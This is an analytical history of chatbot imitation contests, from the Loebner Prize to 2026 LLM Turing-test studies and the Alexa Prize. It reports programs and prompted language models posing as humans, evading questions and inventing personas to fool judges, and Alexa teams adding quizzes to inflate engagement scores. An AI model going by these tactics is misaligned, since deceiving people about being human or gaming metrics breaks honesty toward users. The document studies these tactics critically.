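Hutchens modeled HeX partly on Charles Platt, a journalist and science-fiction writer whom the judges had rated the most human of the confederates in 1994. Platt believed he had won because he showed emotions instead of just answering questions. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) quotes him as saying he had been "moody, irritable, and obnoxious". Hutchens took this as a clue and decided to give his program emotions too.

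That conclusion went beyond the evidence. Platt's award shows that a rude person could still convince the judges that he was human, and his explanation of why he won is only his opinion. A rude program is in a different position from Platt, who could be rude about what a judge had actually said and remember the quarrel five minutes later. HeX was also only mildly rude. In a sample conversation, it replies "it's your business, mate!" to a user who says he feels great, and it refuses to say what it does when asked.

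In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a student at University College Dublin, had written a much ruder program, though not for a contest. It was a version of ELIZA that replaced the therapist's sympathy with insults, disbelief and questions about the user's sex life. If a user typed "yes", it replied "i dont believe it". In 1989 he renamed the program MGonz and connected it to BITNET, a network that linked universities, so that it would answer his messages while he was logged out. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes a stranger at Drake University in Iowa who messaged him on May 2 that year and argued with MGonz for an hour and a half. The stranger noticed its repetition and told it that it sounded like a robot, but he seems to have concluded that Humphrys had assigned his favorite insults to keys on his keyboard.

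Christian explains that insults suit a simple program because remarks in a quarrel are often stateless, meaning that each depends only on the one before it, so a program without memory can keep up. MGonz, which had no memory, first asked the stranger about sex because its list of sex-related words included "there". The subject lasted only because he kept returning to it. Insults also make an irrelevant reply seem human, since an angry person may ignore a question on purpose.

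Humphrys gives at least as much credit to surprise. The stranger did not know he might be talking to a program. Friends who did know had short, dull conversations with MGonz, and when another programmer put it on a website in 1998, users who knew what it was treated it as a program. Even among people who came across it without warning, several gave up immediately, so the Drake conversation was exceptional. MGonz shows that abuse can keep an unsuspecting person talking, but Loebner judges are harder to convince because they know that most of their contacts are machines.

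Having no memory also has a cost, because the program can't tell when it is repeating itself. MGonz had seven replies to messages that began with "You are". If it picked among them at random, the chance of at least one repetition after four such messages would be

1 − (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / 7⁴ ≈ 65%.

A stateless program with a small stock of replies will soon repeat itself, which Hutchens found in the transcripts and considered the most important giveaway. HeX avoided this by keeping a list of the replies it had used, which took very little memory.

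### ALICE and the claim that small talk is stateless

Richard Wallace's ALICE was the most successful program of the next decade, winning in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Grand Text Auto's *Um, Who is saying me won the LOEBNER PRIZE?* (2004) reported the third win, with Jabberwacky in second place. ALICE worked much like ELIZA but on a far larger scale. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace counts about 41,000 pairs of patterns and replies, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. More than 500 volunteers helped to develop it. The program logged messages it could not fully match, and its supervisor wrote replies to the most common ones first. This was efficient because a small number of messages made up a large share of what people typed.

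For everything else ALICE had default replies, which had to fit as many messages as possible without committing the program to anything. Asked whether President Clinton should be impeached, it could answer, "It depends what you mean by 'thinking.'" Wallace compared these replies to those of politicians and to a technique he called "sports talk". As a teenager with no interest in sports, he would respond to "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?"

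Wallace concluded from his experience with ALICE that "most casual conversation is 'stateless'". He acknowledged, however, that a program has to remember a question it asks long enough to make sense of the answer, and that conversations in courtrooms and classrooms have more structure.

Even with these exceptions, Wallace's evidence does not support "most". It comes from conversations with ALICE, and people may stop referring to earlier remarks once they notice that the program can't follow them. One of his own examples also counts against the claim. When someone asks where the robot went to college, it replies, "I told you before, it was Cambridge." A program without memory could give this reply only as a bluff, because it would have no record of its earlier answer.

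More plausibly, enough small talk is stateless for a program to get through part of a short conversation. Judges could still expose it by asking a follow-up question. The International Herald Tribune (2001) judged that year's programs far too clumsy to fool anyone. It also complained about their "puerile coyness", which it took to be a way of covering gaps in the programming. When asked whether it knew what a non sequitur was, one program said that it did but that the answer was a trade secret. ALICE won anyway, because it only had to rank above the other programs.

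### Simulated typing

Hutchens objected that judges could watch messages being typed, which gave them clues beyond the words that Turing had meant to exclude. He still simulated a human typist, as Mauldin had with Julia, using varying speeds, pauses for thought and typing errors, because he thought he had no chance without them. According to Christian, Weintraub's program also faked typing errors. Another contestant had made a program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions per session.

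In 1997 Richard Gibbons of the University of British Columbia entered Julie, a simulated 14-year-old from an educational computer game. Ker reports in *"Julie" vies for title of Most Human Computer* that Julie varied its typing speed to seem like a teenager struggling with the keyboard. Gibbons, like Hutchens, had studied conversations from earlier contests.

A computer can print a whole reply at once without mistakes, so programmers had to do extra work to make their programs type slowly and with errors. They did this because the judges were looking for a human and could see the typing. Slow typing also left the judges less time to ask questions.

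### Could weak technology explain the rest?

Evasion is harder to attribute to the rules. No program of the 1990s could have understood whatever a computer journalist chose to type, so every entrant needed a fallback reply. That limitation doesn't explain which fallback they chose, because an admission of ignorance, a request to rephrase, a proverb and an insult are all stored sentences that take about the same effort to add.

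Whalen's change of approach between 1994 and 1995 is the best evidence that the rules affected this choice. The available technology can't have changed much in a year, and he still disliked non sequiturs. Once the contest no longer restricted topics, he went from answering questions about a subject to inventing a man who had a reason not to know the answers. He explained that he gave the cleaner a narrow view of the world to restrict the conversation. This change is stronger evidence of the rules' influence than his defeat, which depended on a few judges' preferences.

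There is also good evidence that evasive and rude replies did not depend on contests. Humphrys developed MGonz's insults without any contest, and ALICE talked to the public on the web, where evasive answers were useful too. A chatbot's author could want people to keep talking whether or not there was a prize. Wallace once compared about 40 opening lines by how long the resulting conversations lasted. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations and a question about the causes of World War I led to the shortest, although he later lost the original data. However, ALICE is an imperfect example of a chatbot from outside the contests, because Wallace says he designed its personality to play Turing's original game, which involved a man and a woman.

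Humphrys's classmates wrote versions of ELIZA that had memory and analyzed sentences far more thoroughly than his did, but he found their replies banal or awkward. He concluded that writing a good script mattered more than AI. This is one person's opinion of his rivals' work, but it suggests that evasive programs would have remained competitive against modestly more advanced ones.

By 2006 the winning program, Rollo Carpenter's Joan, was learning from its conversations with people online rather than relying only on replies its author had written. MIT Technology Review's *How To Be Human*, by one of that year's four judges, explains that the program had stored several million utterances and searched them for the statistically best response. Joan could sometimes follow the context, and it told a joke after twice saying it wasn't good at them. It also told a judge, "You're a machine." When a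 judge kept asking "Is it safe?", it gave its age as 26 and, two replies later, as 9,432. The conversations lasted 25 minutes, and no program could keep one flowing for long.

Joan's accusation may not have been a tactic. People who talk to chatbots often call them machines, and a program that learns from those people could pick up the phrase. If so, a program could become rude or evasive without its author or the contest's rules causing it.

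Carpenter complained that the contest did not help entrants understand why they had failed. They could read the transcripts, as Hutchens and Gibbons did, but they could not tell from a ranking which reply had counted against them with a judge. An author could easily find and remove an obvious giveaway such as repetition, but it was much harder to learn whether a particular joke or insult had helped.

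## Invented human identities in imitation tests, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 Hugh Loebner let Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading and his colleague Huma Shah redesign the contest. More than a hundred judges first scored thirteen programs in one-to-one conversations. Warwick and Shah invited the six that scored 50 or more to the final, and five took part. Each judge in the final used a split screen, with a program on one side and a person on the other, and had five minutes for both, compared with at least twenty in the previous four contests. The organizers hoped that a program would fool 30 percent of the judges, a figure from Turing's prediction.

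A judge who splits five minutes between two conversations has about two and a half minutes for each. Having to choose between two partners may also lead a judge to pick the program as the human because the person did badly. *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* (Lafsky, 2009) prints an exchange in which a London Times reporter asked one partner whether it was the human or the computer. The partner replied, "What do you think?", and the reporter said that a computer would give that sort of answer. The partner then admitted to not knowing who Sarah Palin was, three weeks before the election in which she was running for US vice president. The reporter wrongly decided that this partner, a French librarian, was the program.

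### Elbot's robot jokes

Elbot won in 2008 by fooling three of the twelve judges, as The Independent reported. Fred Roberts of Artificial Solutions, a company that makes customer service bots, wrote the program. Fooling a fourth judge would have taken it past 30 percent, but with so few judges, one vote doesn't mean much. A program with a one-in-four chance of fooling each judge would fool four or more out of twelve about 35 percent of the time.

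Elbot pointed out that it was a machine even while it was trying to pass as human, according to Gizmodo's *Loebner Winner Doesn’t Believe Turing Test is Proof of AI*. In transcripts that Lafsky reprints, a judge asks whether it understands the point of a Turing test. It replies that some people would fail the test, and asks why they must inflict it on computers. When asked how it is, it describes a dream about a robot production of *The Barber of Seville* that collapsed when the barber noticed that none of the robots had hair.

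When Elbot said it was a robot, a judge could take it for a person pretending to be one, since a program designed to pass would presumably deny being a robot. Warwick told Lafsky that people assume anything with a sense of humor can't be a machine. Jokes also let Elbot respond to questions on subjects it had no information about. Ultra Hal joked too, but it fooled only one judge, so humor alone doesn't explain Elbot's result.

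### Qualifying questions and finals

By 2010 the organizers had gone back to long conversations, of 25 minutes, and were choosing four finalists by how well programs answered a set of questions. Bruce Wilcox, who wrote the winning programs of 2010, 2011, 2014 and 2015 with his wife, Sue, describes how the two stages differed in *Winning the Loebner's* (Wilcox, 2014). The qualifying questions tested common knowledge and memory, such as what a hammer is for, how many letters are in "Bill", or what name the user gave earlier. In the final, the judges decided which program seemed most human.

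Wilcox wrote separate code for the qualifying round. One question was whether Mary or Jim was shorter, given that Tom was taller than Mary, who was taller than Jim. His first program, Suzette, used one rule to split the given statement into two facts and another to recognize that "shorter" reverses "taller". A third rule handled questions about who was tallest. This reasoning was narrow, but it produced a correct answer, whereas a joke would have earned no credit.

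In 2013 Wilcox had not finished his new program, Rose, so he entered what he calls a shell, which had about a fifth of the intended rules and was built for the usual qualifying questions. That year the organizers switched without warning to questions more likely to come up in conversation. Rose only just qualified, in fourth place, and finished third in the final. Cleverbot, which had stored 50 million lines of chat and which Wilcox thought very good at casual talk, had not qualified since 2010.

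Wilcox says that answering the qualifying questions has little to do with chatting, but his own results fit this less well than he suggests. By his account, his programs came first in qualifying in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014, and won the final in three of those years. The same software may have helped with both tasks, though one team's record is too little evidence to be sure.

There is better evidence that a final's result depended on who judged it. In 2011 the organizers added a panel of four junior judges. The adult panel ranked Wilcox's Rosette first of the four finalists, and the junior panel ranked it last.

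### How Wilcox's programs stall

*Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) uses the term "quibbling" for what the Wilcoxes' programs do when they have no proper answer, which is to stall while pretending to have understood. Their 2012 entrant, Angela, first looked for a reply in the current topic, then in other topics that shared a keyword with the user's message, then in a collection of miscellaneous facts about its character. If all of these failed, it tried the quibbles, which the Wilcoxes had sorted by words such as "why", "where" and "do". A question beginning "does he" could get "You'd have to ask him that", whatever the rest of the question was. If no quibble fitted, the program classified the message as one of about 40 kinds of remark, such as a disagreement or a question about the world, and gave a stock reply for that kind.

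Quibbles made up 18 percent of Angela's rules. After most quibbles, Angela moved straight to its next prepared remark or question. This was meant to keep control of the conversation and give the user something new to respond to.

Suzette had handled the same problem by picking at random among a quibble, a one-line joke and moving on. Its developers changed this because users disliked being ignored. When they tried leaving out quibbles in reply to statements, testers complained about that too.

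These complaints weaken the case that the contest caused the stalling. The Wilcoxes wrote Angela, a talking cat, for a phone app with tens of millions of downloads, and they wrote Suzette for another company. Customers wanted a sign that the program had heard them, and a Loebner judge presumably wanted the same. The Wilcoxes would have had a reason to write quibbles even without the contest.

They also gave each program an invented life. Sue Wilcox wrote a 25-page biography of Angela, covering its family, tastes and past, so that several writers could keep the character consistent. The biography also let the program volunteer stories and answer the obvious follow-up questions. This approach had limits in an imitation test. Angela was a talking cat, and Bruce Wilcox says he can't be sure the judges weren't biased against calling a cat the most human contestant.

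Suzette nearly didn't win in 2010. In the first round, a bug made it repeat whatever the judge typed. In the third, the connection failed and the organizers restarted the round a couple of times. The judge in that round then mistook Suzette for the human, and that decision won it the contest outright. Wilcox gives three reasons: a foolish judge, a human confederate who was trying to seem as unhuman as possible, and the code that gave Suzette emotional reactions. Only the emotional reactions were part of his design, and he can't separate their effect from that of the other two.

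### Eugene Goostman

Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen wrote the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. They presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynecologist. Veselov said a boy of 13 was "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The program came second in the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2008. On June 7, 2014, it fooled 33 percent of 30 judges at an event that Kevin Warwick organized at the Royal Society, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

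The character excused two kinds of mistake. Goostman's age accounted for gaps in its knowledge, and its English, supposedly a second language, accounted for bad grammar and misunderstood questions. The effect on a judge can be put in terms of probability. A mistake changes the odds that a contestant is a machine by the ratio

P(mistake | machine) / P(mistake | human).

Suppose a program botches half of its answers and an adult native speaker botches 5 percent. If the judge starts with even odds, one botched answer makes the odds ten to one that the contestant is a machine. If the program claims to be a foreign teenager, and the judge expects such a teenager to botch 25 percent, the same answer makes the odds only two to one. The claim helps only if the judge believes it, and an alert judge might wonder why the organizers had recruited a foreign teenager.

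The character did not explain all of the program's mistakes. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4." It gave the same answer about an ant. A 13-year-old boy knows how many legs a camel has, and the reply shows no difficulty with English.

Goostman also used the older trick of taking over the questioning. It told Aaronson "I still don't know your specialty" and suggested that it might have missed the answer. The same line appears in a 2008 transcript reprinted by Lafsky, where the judge had just given his profession. The program had kept this reply for more than five years, during which the organizers called its performance a near miss and then a historic success.

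Those verdicts depended on very small differences. At a similar event in June 2012, Goostman fooled 29 percent of the judges. With the same 29 percent chance of fooling each judge in 2014, it would have fooled ten or more of 30 about 36 percent of the time.

Warwick defended the announcement by saying that the event had included more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, that it had been independently verified, and that nobody had set the topics in advance. The last point is a fair answer to critics who noted that PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991, since those judges had to stick to whimsical conversation. It does not answer Temtsin and colleagues, who point out that the organizers had turned Turing's prediction into a pass mark. These researchers also think the chatbot's persona as a boy may have made the judges more tolerant.

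The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that an untrained judge could mistake Goostman's wit for understanding, but that its deflections became obvious, and even irritating, to anyone who knew how such programs worked. That seems true of Aaronson's conversation with it. It also suggests that the percentage of judges fooled depended on their experience as well as on the program. Nobody ran Goostman as a native-speaking adult, so we can't tell how many of its ten votes were due to its persona as a boy who wasn't a native speaker.

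A program can also avoid detection by staying silent. In *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* (2017), the two organizers of the 2008 contest collected transcripts in which a hidden contestant had stayed silent. In each case the judge could not say for certain which contestant was the machine. A silent program makes no mistakes for the judge to notice, and a person might also refuse to answer or lose the connection. A silent program would rank poorly against programs that talk well, but a rule that counts only failures to spot the machine gives it full credit.

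### Mitsuku and the last Loebner contests

Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won the Loebner Prize in 2013 and in every year from 2016 to 2019. Worswick has said that for the contest he made it claim to be human and hide abilities that would have revealed it was a program. Mauldin had done the same with Julia's contest mode in the early 1990s, but by Worswick's time chatbots had more abilities to hide. Mitsuku had about 220,000 rules by 2014, according to Wilcox, some twenty times as many as Rose.

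In 2017, the organizers began showing judges whole messages instead of one character at a time, so programs no longer gained anything by imitating the rhythm of a human typist.

In 2019 the organizers of the Loebner Prize dropped the imitation test. For four days at Swansea University, members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to seventeen programs. There were no human confederates, and the visitors knew they were talking to machines. They voted for the most humanlike program and the best overall. A program could now present itself as a machine and still win, and Mitsuku won again. Its earlier victories therefore probably owed something to its conversation as well as its disguise, though it was also the best-known entrant. The contest did not return in 2020.

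### A test that deflection could not pass

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already objected that the Turing test relied on deception and that chatbots got through it with jokes and evasions. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed an alternative test, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. Each item is a short multiple-choice question about what a pronoun refers to. The best-known one says that the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big, and asks what is too big.

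In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar doesn't show which noun is meant, because the two sentences have the same structure. A program that always chose the trophy would get one version right and the other wrong. People work out the answer from knowing how objects fit into containers. The test has no judge to charm, and a program that replies with a joke or a question about the user's job gets no credit.

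At a 2016 contest in New York, the organizers offered $25,000 to any program that matched human performance, which they set at 90 percent. The best entrant answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, so nobody won. Three years later, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* that a language model trained on tens of thousands of similar questions scored 90 percent on the original set.

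Levesque's design made deflection useless, but it may not have measured common sense. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that models could exploit statistical patterns in such questions. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that success on the test had not shown that a model could reason with common sense in general. Fixed questions with known answers are easier to mark than a conversation, but developers can train models on thousands of similar questions.

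### Language models with and without a persona

Language models had the opposite problem in imitation tests, because they conversed well but sounded like assistants. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that judges took GPT-3.5 for a human in 20 percent of games and ELIZA in 22 percent. GPT-4 reached 49.7 percent with the best of several prompts, or written instructions, and real people reached 66 percent.

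In their later study, Jones and Bergen tested the same program with and without an invented identity, a comparison that nobody made with Goostman. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), describes 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. A typical game had eight messages and lasted about four minutes.

The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt added the character of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The percentages show how often the judge picked the program as the human.

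| Program | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate under the same scoring rule and with the same pool of judges. GPT-4o was tested only without a persona, which makes its tie with ELIZA less surprising.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the persona mattered, because the prompt changed the character's age, temperament and writing style together. The researchers had chosen this prompt because it did best of five in a pilot study. An earlier prompt, which Temtsin and colleagues compare to Goostman, had told GPT-4 that it was not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math". Goostman's character provided an excuse for things the program could not do, whereas GPT-4 could do them and had to be told not to.

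Judges most often made small talk, in 61 percent of games, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Weintraub had suggested gibberish in 1991. Asking about the weather, which Warwick had recommended to Lafsky as a way to spot a program, was now among the least effective methods. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who tried strange messages may simply have been better judges.

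Whalen concluded in 1995 that judges disliked "I don't know", but in the new study some judges chose a contestant as human because it lacked some piece of knowledge, which they expected a machine to have. These judges were among the most often right. Judges who noticed a contestant dodging questions or always replying with another question were also unusually accurate. Some who picked ELIZA as the human said that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

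The human witnesses had no coaching, which weakens Jones and Bergen's argument that simple tricks cannot explain the models' success. They reason that a program in a paired test must seem more human than the person beside it at least half the time. But they also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) raises the related objection that a machine should never beat humans at this test and that the best possible score is 50 percent. A program that judges pick as the human 73 percent of the time is distinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen answer that some people also seem more human than others. Their answer is reasonable, but it means that the score measures how well a contestant fits the judge's idea of a human, and a designer can build a program to fit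 that idea.

### Longer games and other languages

Temtsin and colleagues ran untimed games in which only one judge in 37 was mistaken. They have another objection to time limits, which is that a program can use up a fixed period by writing long replies, leaving judges less time for questions.

Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent, and both GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. The change of model makes GPT-5's score hard to compare with GPT-4.5's earlier 73 percent. Among paid online participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65 to 56 percent between the two studies. This is consistent with extra time helping the judges, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

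In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen repeated the test in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026), expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training data. They told ChatGPT 5.2 about the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, who should claim to be human if asked. It allowed the character to forget details, reply evasively, use light humor or sarcasm and be a little inconsistent.

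Most Loebner winners could have used this list of tricks. The researchers had asked only for a way to make a model respond credibly as the imitator, so the goal of the test was enough to produce the tricks without a specific request. The model's training data presumably also included a great deal about earlier Turing tests, and the model may have been repeating what past contestants did.

After 36 games, 17 judges had correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those verdicts were correct. Segersven and Henttonen had also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a clue. They counted the model as passing because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But the sample is small, and the results are also compatible with judges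 who can identify the human about two times in three.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a variant of the imitation test in which 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions, with everyone acting as both judge and contestant. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

An invented character is less useful when the program has to imitate somebody the judge knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it play against the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system and a friend both imitated the researcher, judges preferred the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system faced the researcher, judges correctly chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Random choices would favor the system in at least 7 of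 10 rounds about one time in six.

To keep the game from being too easy, Wellyanto and colleagues gave the players a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In the preliminary games between people, they disqualified anyone who tried to get around the topic by asking unrelated personal questions.

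## The Alexa Prize, 2016 to 2023: star ratings and a twenty-minute target

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016. People talked to the university teams' socialbots through Alexa devices at home, and the socialbots did not have to pass as human. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives Amazon's three reasons for rejecting the Turing test. First, a program can draw on far more knowledge than a person has, so it may converse well without answering as a person would. Second, a program that only has to sound plausible can give replies with little information and skip the harder work of finding something relevant to say. Third, the judge tries to make the program reveal itself, when they should evaluate the conversation.

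The Loebner transcripts support the last two objections. Weintraub won with proverbs and jokes that committed his program to nothing, and judges typed things they would never have said to a stranger. But dropping the pretense of being human didn't by itself remove the incentive to say little, because customers might also give high ratings to vague, cheerful replies.

### How the competition worked

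A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" heard a short message and then talked to a competing bot chosen at random, which did not reveal which university had built it. The customer could stop at any time, and Alexa then asked for a star rating and for comments, which went to the team. The rating question was about speaking with the socialbot again, so a customer could give five stars to a bot that was funny but said things that were wrong.

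Random assignment was a big improvement on the Loebner panels. Each bot met a similar mix of customers, so a difference between two bots' average ratings in the same weeks probably came from the bots. Early in 2017, the organizers, Ram and colleagues, sent more customers to the higher-rated bots to spare people the worst conversations, but during the semifinals every bot got the same share.

The goal was a coherent and engaging twenty-minute conversation rated at least four stars. In 2017, customers' ratings alone decided two of the three finalists. Amazon chose the third after more than a thousand employees had tried the bots and its scientists had reviewed the teams' papers.

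The finals were scored differently. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) explains that in 2018 one person talked to the bot while three judges listened. Each judge independently signaled when the conversation was no longer coherent and engaging enough to continue. The clock stopped when two of the three had signaled, and the judges then gave their stars. The official duration was the median of the three judges' limits. If they would have stopped at 6, 11 and 19 minutes, the conversation counted as 11 minutes long, so a single impatient or indulgent judge could not decide when it ended.

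Customers at home were much less patient. At the end of the 2017 semifinals, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, and only one in ten lasted longer than 5 minutes 43 seconds. Amazon later used this 90th percentile as its main measure of duration, reasoning that it showed how long a bot could keep a really interested person talking.

### How much the ratings could show

Individual ratings were very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The largest possible on a five-star scale is 2, when half the customers give one star and half give five. Averaging *n* ratings reduces the standard error to 1.5/√*n*, so if two bots truly differ by 0.1 stars, each needs about 1,800 ratings before the gap is twice its standard error. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, enough to rank most of the bots.

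Collecting more ratings does not correct for bias in who gives them. In *Building a Socialbot*, a talk on the University of Washington's entry, Ostendorf reports that 43 percent of users declined to rate the bot. Users who were extroverted, agreeable or open to new experiences gave higher ratings. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, Hu, Liu and colleagues also found that agreeable people gave higher ratings, but found no such effect for extroverts.

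The average also depended on what Amazon asked people to judge. Venkatesh and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate the bots specifically on how engaging they were. These raters gave an average of 2.4 stars, while customers in general gave 3. People who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8, and the Amazon employees who helped choose a finalist in 2017 gave ratings 20 percent lower than the public's. The engagement raters' and employees' ratings each had a correlation of 0.93 with the public's, so the ratings were a good way to rank the bots. But four stars was not a fixed standard, because Amazon could have raised or lowered the average by choosing different raters.

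Agreement was much weaker for single conversations. In 2021 Hu and colleagues had outside annotators rate transcripts of 930 conversations that customers had already rated, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.21. Customers had given five stars to a third of the conversations, and the annotators gave five stars to 3 percent.

### Errors, breadth and depth

Amazon also wanted measures that would help the teams identify what to fix. The simplest was the response error rate, the share of a bot's replies that annotators marked as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. Across all the bots it ranged from 21 to 29 percent during the 2017 semifinals.

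To measure breadth, Venkatesh and colleagues used software that sorted each turn into one of 26 domains, such as sports or politics. They assigned every conversation to the domain with the longest unbroken run of turns, then calculated the entropy of the results:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of conversations in domain *i*. If a bot's conversations are spread evenly over four domains, each share is ¼ and contributes ¼ × 2 = ½ bit, for a total entropy of 2 bits. If they are all about films, the entropy is 0. Depth was the average number of consecutive turns in the same domain, so a bot that changes domain every three turns has a depth of 3.

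Suppose a team has time to write twelve good turns of conversation. If it writes three on each of four domains, its bot can reach a breadth of 2 bits of entropy but has a depth of only 3. If it writes all twelve about films, the bot has a depth of 12 and no breadth. A bot could score well on both by letting the customer choose a domain and staying on it for twelve turns, but the team would then have to write 48 turns.

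Bots that had deeper conversations tended to get higher ratings from customers. Across the bots, the correlation with the average rating was 0.73 for depth and a statistically insignificant 0.24 for the breadth measure, which combined entropy with how much the entropy varied. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results with slightly different definitions. The rank correlation with ratings was 0.71 for depth, 0.58 for total conversation length, and 0.29 for an even spread across topics. With only fifteen bots, the difference between depth and length could easily be due to chance.

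Guo and colleagues doubt that the weak result for breadth means customers didn't care about it. Most people talked to a given bot only once, so they could not notice that it said the same things to everyone. One of the top six bots used only 904 different topic keywords in a month of conversations and still had a slightly higher rating than another that used 3,022. A company whose customers talked to the same bot every evening would need to know if its range of topics was this narrow, but could not tell from the contest's ratings.

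Of these measures, error rate correlated most strongly with ratings (−0.88), followed by median duration (0.81). Venkatesh and colleagues also combined the measures into one score. Although this score included the ratings themselves, its correlation with ratings was 0.66, weaker than that of error rate or median duration alone.

### Conversations that last for the wrong reasons

Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that a bot's misunderstandings can lengthen a conversation but, based on a random sample of conversations, call the effect "negligible". They don't give the sample's size or a count of what they found in it.

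Their correlations support them better than the sample does. Two quantities that are both strongly related to a third can't be unrelated to each other. If the figures come from the same set of bots, the correlation between error rate and duration has to lie within

(−0.88 × 0.81) ± √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.81²)],

which is between −0.99 and −0.43. The bots that made more errors must have had shorter conversations, presumably because customers gave up on them. Misunderstanding was not what put bots at the top of the duration ranking.

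Errors could have lengthened individual conversations. The average conversation had twelve turns, so an error rate of about a quarter means three bad replies, and each attempt by the user to correct one adds another turn. The Stanford AI Lab, whose bot Chirpy Cardinal came second in 2020, found that many users carried on after an error without complaining, and some explained to the bot what it had got wrong. Duration was a reasonable way to compare bots, but it overstated how much worthwhile conversation people were having.

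The 2017 teams lengthened conversations more directly by adding games and quizzes, which were also meant to raise their ratings. The average number of turns jumped at the end of the semifinals and again in the last week of September, and Khatri and colleagues attribute both jumps to these additions. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes each time and banned them from the 2018 competition.

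This is some of the best evidence from the contests that a score changed what entrants built. The jumps happened within a single season, so better technology can't explain them. Amazon states the teams' motive, although that would be more convincing coming from the teams themselves. It isn't obvious that customers lost anything, since people who play a quiz for ten minutes may well enjoy it and want to come back. The quizzes suited both the rating question and the measure of duration, but the organizers objected because they had wanted conversation.

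### What the teams built

The University of Washington's Sounding Board won in 2017. Ostendorf says the team had planned on debates, collaborative storytelling and a single neural network that would learn to converse from data. Instead, it built software that collected material from the web every day, filtered out anything offensive or depressing, and linked the rest by topic. A manager program chose among small routines that told a fact or a joke, discussed a film or a news story, asked questions from a personality test, or offered a menu of topics. The team had noticed that people liked learning something new and disliked old or unpleasant news.

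Ostendorf acknowledges that the bot's limited abilities "drove a dialog strategy of shallow conversations". In one of her examples, the bot reads out a headline about Taylor Swift and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the user asks to hear more. The bot can't explain the article, so it asks whether the user has heard anything about the ACLU. The user says no and asks what it is, then tries again: "I like your information about Taylor Swift. Tell me more about that." The bot responds to the word "information" with advice, supposedly from a friend, about checking for stolen information. ELIZA had used keywords in much the same way, with a far smaller library.

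Topic-hopping, or moving to a new subject before the current one exposes the system's limits, was common. Khatri and colleagues report that many of the 2018 teams had their bots change the subject quickly, often to something unrelated, and that the bots tended to steer toward subjects they handled well, especially films. Gunrock, the 2018 winner, was still available to some customers in 2020 as a reference, and 37 percent of its interactions were about films, compared with 5 to 20 percent for the 2020 finalists.

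The star ratings probably did not cause topic-hopping, because customers gave lower ratings to bots that did it. Those ratings may have been lower partly because bots changed the subject when the conversation was already going badly. But the correlation between ratings and depth also suggests that customers preferred depth, so a team that cared only about stars had good reason to stay on a subject. Most teams could not. The bots also had to work from error-filled transcripts of speech, such as one Ostendorf gives that begins "yeah can i get my butt hampshire suspense". Asking the user to repeat such a sentence often didn't help, so changing the topic remained one of her team's last resorts.

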